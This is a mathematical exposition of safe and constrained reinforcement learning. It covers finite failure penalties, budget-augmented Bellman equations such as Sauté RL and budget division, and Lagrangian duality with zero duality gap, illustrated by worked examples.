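In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that there is a finite penalty $p^*$ such that, for every $p > p^*$, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and also optimal for the constrained problem. They call the resulting value function a safe value function. The theorem covers a broad class of deterministic systems, in discrete or continuous time and with finitely or infinitely many states and actions. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some policy attains the supremum of the penalised problem, and that every agent outside the viable set fails within some fixed time $T_f$.

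The proof compares leaving the viable set with staying in it. An agent that leaves fails at most $T_f$ steps after arriving outside, so discounting can shrink the penalty by at most a factor $\gamma^{T_f}$ from then on. The reward it can collect before failing is bounded, so a large enough penalty makes every exit worse than the worst outcome of staying. In discrete time the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[ r_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{unsafe}} - r_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - v_{\min} \right].$$

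Here $r_{\text{out}}$ is the largest reward outside the viable set, $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ the largest reward for any state-action pair that doesn't keep the agent viable, $r_{\text{stay}}$ the smallest reward for a pair that does, and $v_{\min}$ the smallest optimal safe value of any viable state. In the dash example, $T_f = 0$ because the agent lands directly in the failure set, and the formula gives $(15-1)/0.9 - 10 \approx 5.56$, as before. In general, the formula may give a larger number than necessary.

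The threshold grows exponentially with the delay before failure. If the agent earns nothing between the dash and the failure, the required penalties are:

| Steps from dash to failure | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.56 |
| 10 | 14.3 |
| 50 | 970 |
| 100 | about 188,000 |

It therefore helps to impose the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable, and to impose it repeatedly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, a 2022 paper on deterministic problems, applies a penalty $C$ at every step after failure. If every unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps, its proof derives the condition $C > (r_{\max} - r_{\min})/\gamma^H - r_{\max}$ by comparing the maximum reward until failure with the minimum reward forever. For the dash, the threshold is about 0.556 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of 5.56.

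The penalty needed for failure also depends on the task's rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. If it earns a reward only for resting at its target point, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 whenever it is near the target distance, regardless of speed, the penalty has to be about 111, because some satellites that can no longer avoid failure also earn rewards. Subtracting reward for high speeds and thruster use instead raises the required penalty to about 136, because some safe trajectories now have low values.

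The bound on the time to failure can't simply be dropped. Suppose an agent can stay put for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a state where it picks any whole number $n$ and fails $n$ steps later. The discounted penalty is $0.9^{n+1}p$, which is less than 1 for large enough $n$, however large $p$ is. For a penalty of 1,000, $n = 65$ is enough to make jumping worthwhile. The penalised problem also has no optimal policy, since a longer delay is always better. The deletion procedure can't remove the state where the agent picks $n$ in any finite number of rounds, because each round deletes only one more value of $n$.

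Exactness also fails if the agent gets a bonus for the entropy of its policy, that is, for acting more randomly. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, point out that this agent gives every action positive probability, so no finite penalty makes it fully safe. A large enough penalty brings its policy as close as we like to the constrained optimum, and above a finite threshold the agent's most likely action in each viable state is safe. In the dash example with a bonus weight of 1 and a penalty of 20, the agent dashes with a probability of about 2 in a million at each step, so it still fails eventually, but it stays forever if it is deployed to always take its most likely action.

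### Random transitions with finitely many policies to check

A finite penalty is also enough in every finite MDP with random transitions. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it has a deterministic stationary optimal policy. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and each one that is unsafe from a viable state has $\rho(\pi) > 0$ there, so the largest of their ratios is finite. Any penalty above this maximum makes all the unsafe deterministic stationary policies suboptimal. It also excludes unsafe optimal policies that randomise or use memory. Such a policy would take an unsafe maximising action in some viable state, and a deterministic stationary policy taking the same action would then be optimal too.

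In the van example, the most tempting unsafe action is the shortcut. Taking it once and then driving safely improves on the safe return from $(2,2)$ by about 2.12, before counting the penalty. The shortcut leads to failure two steps later with probability 0.01, so a penalty of $p$ reduces the score by $0.01 \times 0.81\,p = 0.0081\,p$. A penalty above about 262 is therefore enough.

Miller and colleagues give a formula that doesn't require solving the problem first. With $n$ states and non-negative rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, a penalty of

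$$\frac{r_{\max}}{q\,\gamma^n(1-\gamma)}$$

is enough, where $q$ is the smallest probability of any possible path of $n$ steps. For deterministic systems $q = 1$. The van problem has six states, counting failure as one, and $q = 0.0099$, so the formula gives about 19,000. If we know only that no positive transition probability is below 0.01, the worst-case estimate is $q \ge 0.01^6$ and the penalty rises to about $1.9 \times 10^{14}$. A number that large can swamp the task rewards in a learning program.

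In their aircraft and vehicle simulations, Miller and colleagues used the formula for deterministic systems with the episode length in place of $n$. For 400 steps, $\gamma = 0.995$ and a reward of 1 per step, this gives a manageable penalty of about 1,500. The trained switching policies were safe in all the reported scenarios and often used the untrusted controller far more than existing methods. But in two of the harder scenarios, a method based on computing reachable states used the untrusted controller more, so the learned policies were safe but not optimal. The theorem guarantees an optimal policy only if the learning algorithm solves the penalised problem exactly.

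*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies undiscounted tasks that end in either a goal or a failure. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of failure, which still makes sense when no state is viable. Their sufficient penalty is proportional to $D/C$, where $D$ is the longest expected time to finish and $C$ measures the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of failure. As $C$ shrinks to zero, the required penalty grows without limit. With infinitely many actions, these differences in failure probability can be arbitrarily small within a single problem.

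### Infinitely many actions and no sufficient penalty

Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has one viable state. Action 0 earns 1 and is safe. For each $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, action $n$ earns an extra $\tfrac1n$ but leads to failure with probability $\tfrac1{n^2}$. The deletion procedure removes every action except 0, so the optimal safe value is 10.

With a penalty $p$, taking action $n$ once and action 0 ever after scores

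$$1 + \frac1n + 0.9\Big[\Big(1 - \frac1{n^2}\Big)10 - \frac{p}{n^2}\Big] = 10 + \frac1n - \frac{0.9\,(10+p)}{n^2}.$$

This is more than 10 whenever $n > 0.9\,(10+p)$. So for every finite penalty, infinitely many unsafe actions are still worth taking, because the chance of failure shrinks faster than the extra reward.

| Penalty | Best action | Penalised value | Average steps to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
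| 100 | $n = 198$ | 10.025 | about 39,000 |
| 10,000 | $n = 18{,}018$ | 10.0003 | about 325 million |

A larger penalty brings the value closer to 10 and makes failure rarer, but the optimal agent still fails eventually with probability one. If the extra reward were $\tfrac1{n^2}$ instead of $\tfrac1n$, it would shrink at the same rate as the risk, so the ratio of gain to risk would be bounded. Even a penalty of zero would then be enough, because an agent that fails loses its future rewards.

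This example meets all the assumptions of the theorem on safe value functions, except that its transitions are random. Rewards are at most 2, the agent fails immediately after leaving the viable state, and the penalised problem has an optimal policy for each $p$. The action set is also compact, since the actions approach action 0 as $n$ grows, and rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in this limit.

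The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because Massiani and colleagues state it only for deterministic dynamics. They expect their results to extend to random disturbances if the viable set is replaced by the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. By the argument above, they are right for finite problems. With infinitely many actions, the extension needs a further condition. One sufficient condition is that every unsafe action has at least a fixed positive probability of taking the agent out of the viable set, and that an agent outside the set has at least a fixed positive probability of failing within a fixed number of steps.

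If no state is viable, Massiani and colleagues recommend allowing limited risk. They expect that penalising failure would make the agent's policy worse in that case. They also show that a penalty can't reliably replace a constraint that allows a positive risk, because the penalised problem may have unsafe optimal policies as well as safe ones.

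## Can tracking the remaining budget restore a Bellman equation?

Adding the remaining budget to the state restores a Bellman equation for both almost-sure and expected limits on discounted cost. Under an almost-sure limit, a simple formula updates the budget after each step. Under an expected-cost limit, the agent also has to divide the budget among the states it might reach next, which can make the equation much harder to solve.

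### The equation for almost-sure limits

Let $z$ be the most that the agent's discounted cost may come to from now on. If the next action costs $c$, then $z - c$ is left for later. Later costs carry an extra factor of $\gamma$, so from the next step's point of view the remaining budget is $(z-c)/\gamma$. With $V(s,z) = -\infty$ for $z < 0$, the Bellman equation is

$$V(s,z) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V\Big(s', \frac{z - c(s,a)}{\gamma}\Big) \Big\}.$$

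Splicing works again here, because every branch with positive probability has to stay within the new budget on its own.

In the one-state example with an almost-sure limit of 5, the only safe policy that sees just the state is to always go slow, with value 0. Once the agent also sees $z$, the equation becomes

$$V(z) = \max\big\{\,1 + 0.9\,V\big(\tfrac{z-1}{0.9}\big),\ \ 0.9\,V\big(\tfrac{z}{0.9}\big)\big\}.$$

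The solution is $V(z) = \min(z, 10)$ for $z \ge 0$. If $z < 1$, going fast makes the budget negative, and going slow gives $0.9 \times z/0.9 = z$. If $z \ge 1$, going fast gives $1 + \min(z-1,\,9) = \min(z,10)$, and going slow gives $\min(z,9)$, which is no larger. At $z = 5$ the value is 5, as before.

The fixed timetable from earlier sections now becomes a rule to go fast whenever $z \ge 1$. Starting from 5, the budget falls to 0.59 after six fast steps. It then grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ with each slow step until it passes 1 at $t = 11$, when the agent goes fast again. Other rules are also optimal, since the two actions tie whenever $z$ is between 1 and 9. Above 9 the agent has to go fast, because going fast at every step from tomorrow on would use only 9 of today's budget.

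Piunovskiy (2006) proved in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* that such equations hold even for continuous states and actions, under compactness and continuity conditions. An optimal policy then exists that is deterministic and depends only on the time, the state and the cost so far. If rewards are bounded, the equation in $z$ has only one bounded, semicontinuous solution on the pairs $(s,z)$ from which a safe policy exists.

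Rewards and costs can also have different discount factors, since only the cost's factor enters the budget update. In the earlier example, the factors were 0.9 for rewards and 0.5 for costs, and the budget was 1. If the agent goes fast immediately, it uses the whole budget and gets a return of 1. If it goes slow for the first step, the budget doubles to 2. Each fast step after that leaves the budget at $(2-1)/0.5 = 2$, so the agent can go fast forever and get a return of 9.

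### How much budget each action needs

An action is safe only if the remaining budget covers both the damage it does and the damage that may follow. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* works out the budget needed when each step does either 0 or 1 unit of damage, there is no discounting, and every run eventually ends. If the agent may suffer at most $\Delta$ units of damage, its remaining budget $k$ is an integer between 0 and $\Delta$, so adding $k$ to the state creates only $\Delta + 1$ copies of each original state $s$. The constraint is then never to suffer damage when $k = 0$. Policies that depend only on the pair $(s,k)$ can match the return of any safe history-dependent policy.

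The least budget that makes action $a$ safe in state $s$ satisfies

$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'} \Big[ \mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \Big],$$

where the maximum is over the next states that can occur, and $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if damage is possible on the way there. A policy is safe if and only if it never takes an action with $k_*(s,a) > k$. As with the barrier function for zero tolerance, small probabilities count in full. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to two unavoidable units of damage, it needs a budget of 2.

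This equation has many solutions, because adding the same whole number to every value gives another one. In the earlier example, going left does one unit of damage and going right ends the run safely, so the least budgets are 1 and 0. The values 4 and 3 also satisfy the equation if the end state has value 3, but an agent that relied on them would refuse to go right with a budget of 2. The paper proves that starting from 0 everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives the smallest solution, which is the correct one.

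Discounting removes the ambiguity because the corresponding equation, $K(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{s'} \min_{a'} K(s',a')$, has only one bounded solution when $\gamma < 1$. In the one-state example, fast needs a budget of 1 and slow needs 0.

### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to deep reinforcement learning in *Sauté RL* ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented"). Their software wraps a simulated environment, adds $z$ to what the agent observes, and replaces the task cost with a large number $n$ at every step where $z$ is negative. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on the modified environment. If the starting budget varies during training, one policy can learn to handle a range of budgets.

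They prove that the Bellman equation holds for every finite $n$, and that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as $n$ grows. Convergence of values doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy is safe for any particular $n$, as the last section's example with infinitely many actions showed. In the one-state example, though, a small penalty is enough to make the optimal policy safe. An agent that overspends gets a reward of 1 and then loses $n$ at every later step, for a total of $1 - 9n$, so overspending is never worthwhile if $n > \tfrac19$.

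In a later paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), four of the same researchers argue that the budget is often crucial for limits on average cost too. They describe a robot with two safe paths through a hazardous area. Where the paths cross, the robot has to keep track of which one it took, because switching paths would exceed the limit. This argument is strong if every run must be safe, but for a limit on expected discounted cost, a stationary policy is enough without the budget if rewards and costs share a discount factor. The budget can still help with training. In the paper's experiments, starting with a strict budget and gradually loosening it reduced violations during learning.

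### When the budget has too many possible values

The enlarged problem gets harder as the number of possible remaining budgets grows. If each step's cost is a whole number from 0 to 10, there are at most 301 different total costs after 30 steps. If the first step costs either 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4, and so on, there are $2^{30}$ possible totals after 30 steps, about a billion.

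McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. They study problems with finitely many steps and anytime constraints, which limit the running total at every step. Some deterministic policy that depends on the time, the state and the running total is optimal. Their algorithm finds it by listing the totals an agent could reach without breaking the limit and then solving an ordinary MDP.

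Finding an optimal policy is still NP-hard, even with one state and two actions, because the agent may have to solve a knapsack problem by taking or leaving one item at each step. With two constraints, finding any safe policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a poor approximation to the best safe return unless P = NP.

Rounding the costs makes the problem smaller, but the optimal value can jump when a cost or budget changes slightly. For example, if the only rewarding action costs 1, lowering the budget from 1 to 0.999 rules it out. McMahan and Zhu therefore round in a way that never overestimates costs. Their policy earns at least the optimal safe value but may exceed the budget by a small chosen amount. The method takes polynomial time if the largest cost isn't too big. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends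 this kind of guarantee to a broad class of constraints, including limits on expected cost and on the probability of exceeding a budget. McMahan also proves that no polynomial-time method can do better in general unless P = NP.

### Dividing an expected budget

For expected costs, the agent can't simply give each next state the budget $(z-c)/\gamma$. Some states may need more than that, and the agent can pay for them by spending less elsewhere. Chen and Blankenship (2004), in *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control*, solve this by making the division part of the action. The agent chooses an action $a$ and a budget $w(s')$ for every possible next state:

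$$V(s,z) = \max_{a,\,w} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V\big(s', w(s')\big) \Big\}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') \le z.$$

Here $V(s,z)$ is the best return from $s$ over deterministic, possibly history-dependent policies whose expected cost is at most $z$. It is $-\infty$ if no such policy exists.

Both halves of the usual proof now work. Given any safe policy, let $w(s')$ be its expected cost from $s'$ onwards. These budgets satisfy the constraint, and the policy returns at most $V(s', w(s'))$ from each $s'$, so the left side can't exceed the right. Conversely, the agent can take any action and division of the budget that the constraint allows, then follow a different policy from each next state. If each policy's expected cost is within that state's budget, the combined cost is at most $z$. Chen and Blankenship use a contraction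 argument to prove that their equation has exactly one solution.

In Haviv's example, the budget applies to the long-run frequency of bad states, so there is no discounting and the budgets only have to average to the original one. Chain 1 needs 0.2 whatever the agent does. With a budget of 0.125 at $x$, this leaves 0.05 for $y$, since $\tfrac12(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.125$. This is the cap that Chong and colleagues derived from a known optimal plan, but here it comes out of the maximisation. If chain 2 has a bad-state frequency of exactly 0.05, the best deterministic plans are:

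| Budget at $x$ | Given to chain 1 | Given to $y$ | Action at $y$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | – | – | – | $-\infty$ |
| 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.05 | $a$ | \$5 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $b$ | \$10 |

An agent that starts at $y$ with a budget of 0.125 chooses $b$, while one that arrives there from $x$ with 0.05 left chooses $a$. The plans are consistent because these are different states of the enlarged problem, so an agent that replans with its current $z$ has no reason to change its plan.

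To allow randomisation, the agent also chooses a probability for each action and sets a separate budget for each pair of action and next state, so that only the average over all pairs has to stay within $z$. In the one-state example with a budget of 5, tossing a fair coin has an expected cost of $\tfrac12$. The next budget is then $(5 - \tfrac12)/0.9 = 5$ whichever way the coin lands, so the agent can keep tossing the same coin forever.

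Piunovskiy and Mao (2000), in *Constrained Markovian decision processes*, had earlier avoided dividing the budget by tracking the probability distribution over states and a single budget for all branches. An action in their equation is a rule that gives the action probabilities in every state. Piunovskiy works through an example with one server, which is either free or busy, so a single number describes the distribution. Customers who arrive while the server is busy are lost, and faster service costs extra. With a limit on expected service cost, the expected loss falls in proportion to the budget until the limit stops mattering, and many policies are optimal. If the undiscounted service cost must instead stay within the budget on every run, the only optimal policy is to serve fast whenever the server is busy and the budget covers it.

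### What the division costs to compute

The division $w$ contains one number for every possible next state. With ten next states and 100 budget levels, there are $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ divisions for each combination of state, action and current budget, although most of them break the constraint.

Randomisation makes this search much easier. The value is then concave in the budget, so the agent can give each branch the minimum it needs and allocate the rest where it adds the most value per unit. In the earlier lottery example, saving after a win and going without the yacht after a loss uses 0.185 of the allowed risk of 0.3. Buying the yacht adds 50 units of satisfaction per unit of risk, while squandering adds about 21, so all of the remaining 0.115 goes towards the yacht. The total is $12 + 0.115 \times 50 = 17.75$, as before. If the person can't randomise, choosing between branches becomes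 a knapsack problem. Buying the yacht would use 0.18, which is more than the remaining 0.115, so only squandering, which uses 0.095, fits.

The budget also takes a continuum of values. No policy's total discounted cost can exceed $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, so budgets up to that amount are enough. In the one-state example this range is 0 to 10, and a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 1,001 points. *A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm* (2015) proves that the error of such grids shrinks in proportion to the spacing for a class of risk constraints that includes expected cost. *Non-randomized policies for constrained Markov decision processes* (Chen and Feinberg, 2007) shows that, for policies that don't randomise, finite-horizon values converge to the infinite-horizon value as the number of steps grows.

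In a finite discounted problem with a single budget and starting distribution, the linear program is usually simpler. The recursion is more useful for solving many budgets at once, ruling out randomisation, or producing a plan that remains optimal when the problem is solved again partway through.

### Using a policy as the budget

Hyeong Soo Chang replaces the numerical budget with a policy in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*. A threshold policy $\tau$ sets the limit in each state $s$ to its own expected cost there, $J_c^\tau(s)$, and a safe policy has to stay within this limit from every state. Chang considers only stationary deterministic policies. One way to keep them safe is to allow an action only if taking it once and then following $\tau$ costs no more than $\tau$ does:

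$$c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J_c^\tau(s') \le J_c^\tau(s).$$

Any policy $g$ that uses only allowed actions is safe, and can itself serve as the threshold at the next step. This gives the equation

$$V(s,\tau) = \max_g \Big\{ r(s,g(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,g(s))\, V(s',g) \Big\},$$

where $g$ ranges over the policies that use only actions allowed by $\tau$. Chang proves that the equation has a unique solution and that for each $\tau$ a single policy attains it from every state. To find this policy, the agent can delete the disallowed actions and solve an ordinary MDP.

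The solution may be lower than the true safe value, because the test calculates future cost as if the agent will follow $\tau$ after the next step. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$. In state $x$, the agent can stop at a cost of 1 for no reward, or move to state $y$ at no cost for a reward of 10. In $y$, it can stop at a cost of 4 for no reward, or at a cost of 1 for a reward of 1. The threshold policy $\tau$ stops in $x$ and takes the exit with a cost of 4 in $y$, so the cost limits are 1 in $x$ and 4 in $y$. Moving to $y$ fails the test because $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ exceeds 1, so the equation gives $x$ a value of 0. But moving to $y$ and then stopping at a cost of 1 satisfies both limits, since the discounted cost is 0.9 from $x$ and 1 from $y$, and it returns 10.9.

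Chang therefore adds an improvement procedure that repeats the test with the best policy found so far. In this example, the first round finds the low-cost exit, so the second round allows the move to $y$ and reaches 10.9. In general, the procedure never makes the policy worse, but it may stop before reaching the best safe policy.

### Sharing the spare budget equally

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, avoid searching over divisions by fixing one in advance. They study offline learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data and can't experiment. Let $C^*(s)$ be the lowest expected discounted cost from $s$, and $C^*(s,a)$ the lowest after taking action $a$ there. An action is allowed if $C^*(s,a) \le z$, and the next budget is

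$$w(s') = C^*(s') + \frac{z - C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Each next state gets the minimum it needs plus an equal share of what is left. Averaging over next states gives $c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = z$, so this division always satisfies the constraint in Chen and Blankenship's equation. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent that takes only allowed actions never runs out of them and meets the original limit on expected cost.

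Giving each branch an equal share of the leftover budget can waste some of it. In Haviv's example with a limit of 0.125, nothing is left over, and the formula gives the correct 0.2 and 0.05. With a limit of 0.15, the minimum from $x$ is still 0.125, so both branches get an extra 0.025. Chain 1 can't use its share, and $y$ has 0.075, which is too little for action $b$. The average reward stays at \$5, although a better division would raise it to \$10. The rule can also lose value when transitions are deterministic, because it rules out actions that an agent could take with some probability, but not with certainty, and stay within the budget.

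The restriction simplifies learning because the lowest costs don't depend on the rewards. The method first estimates these costs from the data. It then attaches randomly chosen budgets to the recorded transitions and trains a standard offline algorithm on the result, which gives one policy for all budgets.

In grid worlds where the exact optimum was known, the method's reward fell only slightly short of it when movements were noisy, and the gap shrank as the noise did. Brahmanage and Kumar also tested the method on 38 standard tasks against four others that adapt to different budgets. On average it kept costs within the limit in all three groups of tasks, and it had the highest reward among the methods that did so. In the nine driving tasks its average normalised reward was 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the next best safe method. Individual runs varied widely and some exceeded their limits.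 This is possible because the safety proof assumes exact values of $C^*$, but the method has to estimate them.

### Tracking violations of a long-run average

A limit on a long-run average leaves no fixed budget to use up, because an agent can overspend for a million steps and make up for it later. Yu, Bae and Lee instead track how far the agent has fallen behind. In their problem, a safety score $g(s,a)$ between $-1$ and 1 must average at least 0. The extra state variable $z$ starts at 0 and changes to $z' = z - g(s,a)$ after each step, so a positive $z$ is the accumulated violation. The agent then maximises a modified reward

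$$r(s,a) + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z').$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero for negative $z$, rises quadratically up to $z = W$, and then rises linearly with slope $\Lambda$. Further violations therefore don't reduce the modified reward while the agent is well under the limit, but reduce it by up to $\Lambda$ per unit once the agent is far over. When the modified rewards are summed over $T$ steps, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel, leaving the total original reward minus $\Phi$ of the final violation. The Bellman equation for this enlarged problem has no constraint, but it describes a softened problem in which the agent may break the limit and receive less reward.

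This design is meant for learning efficiently when the transition probabilities are unknown. The reward is a fixed function of the enlarged state, whereas primal-dual methods adjust a penalty during learning and so keep changing the reward the agent maximises. Yu, Bae and Lee prove that, with high probability, both the regret (the shortfall in total reward relative to the best safe stationary policy) and the total violation over $T$ steps grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee for an efficient algorithm in weakly communicating problems was $T^{2/3}$.

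The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its budget grid is large. For a million steps, the grid can have about 4 billion levels, and the running time grows as $T^{5/2}$. The algorithm also requires as inputs how much slack some policy has in the constraint and how much the optimal policy's values vary between states. In experiments with 32,000 steps, it had lower regret and constraint violation than the earlier method with the $T^{2/3}$ guarantee.

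The theorem assumes that a stationary policy attains the optimal safe value, but none does in the earlier two-state problem with value $\tfrac12$. Tracking $z$ would still help there. If $g$ is the utility minus $\tfrac12$, then $z$ rises by $\tfrac12$ for each step the agent stays in state 1 and falls by $\tfrac12$ for each step in state 2. Over a million steps, an agent could stay in state 1 until $z$ reaches 1,000, move to state 2 until $z$ is back to 0, and repeat. It would switch only about 500 times, so its total reward would be within about $\sqrt{T}$ of $T/2$, and its violation would never be much above $\sqrt{T}$. The theorem does not show that the algorithm would find such a policy.

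## What does the Lagrangian Bellman equation recover?

Tracking the remaining budget restores a Bellman equation but enlarges the state space. The Lagrangian method keeps the original states and subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, instead of limiting the total cost. In a finite problem with limits on expected discounted costs, the Bellman equation with the right penalty gives the optimal safe value exactly, though it may not determine which policy attains that value. For some other constraints and policy classes, it gives only an upper bound.

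### A price in place of a limit

Let $\lambda \ge 0$ be the price per unit of cost, or Lagrange multiplier. The Lagrangian of a policy is its return plus a credit for unused budget, or minus a charge for overspending:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big).$$

For a fixed price, $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of $r - \lambda c$. Maximising the Lagrangian is therefore an ordinary MDP with that reward, and its optimal value $v_\lambda$ satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation:

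$$v_\lambda(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_\lambda(s') \Big\}.$$

The budget doesn't appear in this equation. It enters only when we add the credit $\lambda d$ at the end, which gives the largest value of the Lagrangian:

$$D(\lambda) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, v_\lambda(s) + \lambda d.$$

$D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the optimal safe value $V_{\text{safe}}$. If $\pi$ is safe, then $d - J_c(\pi) \ge 0$, so $J_r(\pi) \le L(\pi,\lambda) \le D(\lambda)$. This argument doesn't depend on the form of the constraint, so it also holds for the other kinds of constraint discussed below. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound over $\lambda$ and $V_{\text{safe}}$.

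Finding the lowest bound is a convex problem because the Lagrangian is affine in $\lambda$ for each policy, and $D(\lambda)$ is the supremum of these affine functions over policies. With $M$ constraints, there are $M$ multipliers to choose, however many states the problem has.

In the one-state example with a budget of 5, the equation is

$$v = \max\{1 - \lambda + 0.9\,v,\ 0.9\,v\},$$

so $v = 10\max(1-\lambda, 0)$ and $D(\lambda) = 10\max(1-\lambda,0) + 5\lambda$.

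| Price $\lambda$ | Best policy at this price | Its expected cost | Upper bound $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fast | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Always fast | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | Any policy | 0 to 10 | 5 |
| 1.5 | Always slow | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | Always slow | 0 | 10 |

The lowest bound is 5, at $\lambda = 1$, and equals the optimal safe value. There is no duality gap.

### Why the bound is tight for expected discounted costs

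Write $V(b)$ for the optimal safe value with budget $b$. As shown earlier, $V$ is concave and never falls as the budget grows. A concave function lies on or below a straight line that touches its graph at $b = d$. If this line has slope $\lambda^*$, then $\lambda^* \ge 0$ and

$$V(b) \le V(d) + \lambda^*(b - d) \quad \text{for every } b.$$

Any policy $\pi$ is safe for a budget equal to its own cost, so $J_r(\pi) \le V(J_c(\pi)) \le V(d) + \lambda^*(J_c(\pi) - d)$. Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi, \lambda^*) \le V(d)$ for every policy, so $D(\lambda^*) \le V_{\text{safe}}$. Since $D(\lambda^*)$ is also an upper bound on $V_{\text{safe}}$, the two are equal.

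The proof relies on the concavity of $V$, which follows from the earlier linear program over occupancy measures. That standard constrained MDPs have no duality gap has been known since at least Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for compact state and action sets, which may be continuous, also by showing that $V$ is concave. The result isn't obvious because the return is not a concave function of the action probabilities, and non-concave problems often have a gap.

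Their theorem assumes the Slater condition, that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. This guarantees that the touching line has a finite slope, since $V$ is then finite on both sides of $d$. It also limits how large the price can be. If some policy $\bar\pi$ leaves an amount $\xi$ of the budget unused, then $V_{\text{safe}} = D(\lambda^*) \ge J_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\xi$, so

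$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V_{\text{safe}} - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

Ding and colleagues use this bound to limit the range of multipliers their algorithms search. In the one-state example, always going slow returns 0 and leaves a slack of 5 in the constraint, so $\lambda^* \le 5/5 = 1$, which is the exact value of $\lambda^*$.

A finite problem doesn't need the Slater condition for the bound to be tight. $V$ is piecewise linear there, so a touching line with finite slope exists even at the smallest budget for which a safe policy exists. Without the condition, however, the optimal multipliers have no upper limit. In the one-state example with a budget of 0, every multiplier of at least 1 gives the correct value of 0. Yu and colleagues likewise need the condition only to bound the multiplier. Their theorem that long-run average problems have no gap in weakly communicating models doesn't require it.

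With infinitely many actions, an optimal multiplier $\lambda$ may not exist. Suppose an agent makes one decision, choosing a number $a$ between 0 and 1 for a reward of $a$ and a cost of $a^2$. Then $V(b) = \sqrt b$ for budgets up to 1, and its slope is infinite at $b = 0$. With a budget of 0 the safe value is 0, but $D(\lambda) = 1/(4\lambda)$ for $\lambda \ge \tfrac12$, which approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it. In the earlier example, no finite penalty prevented failure for the same reason. Forbidding failure is a constraint with a budget of zero, and no policy can have a negative probability of failure, so the Slater condition can't hold.

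### When a solution of the equation is optimal

Chong and colleagues set out conditions that together guarantee optimality. They state them for long-run averages, but the discounted version is simpler. A policy $\pi^*$ is optimal among the safe policies if some price $\lambda$ satisfies the following:

1. The policy is safe: $J_c(\pi^*) \le d$.
2. The price is non-negative.
3. Either the price is zero or the policy uses the whole budget: $\lambda\,(d - J_c(\pi^*)) = 0$. This is complementary slackness.
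4. The function $v_\lambda$ solves the modified Bellman equation.
5. In every state it reaches, $\pi^*$ chooses only actions that attain the maximum in that equation.

For any other safe policy $\pi$,

$$J_r(\pi) \le L(\pi,\lambda) \le D(\lambda) = L(\pi^*,\lambda) = J_r(\pi^*).$$

The first inequality uses the safety of $\pi$ and the non-negative price. The two equalities use conditions 5 and 3.

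In a finite discounted problem, every optimal safe policy $\pi^*$ also satisfies these conditions at any optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. Because there is no duality gap, $D(\lambda^*) = J_r(\pi^*) \le L(\pi^*,\lambda^*) \le D(\lambda^*)$, so all three quantities are equal. Therefore $\pi^*$ maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, and $\lambda^*$ times the unused budget is zero.

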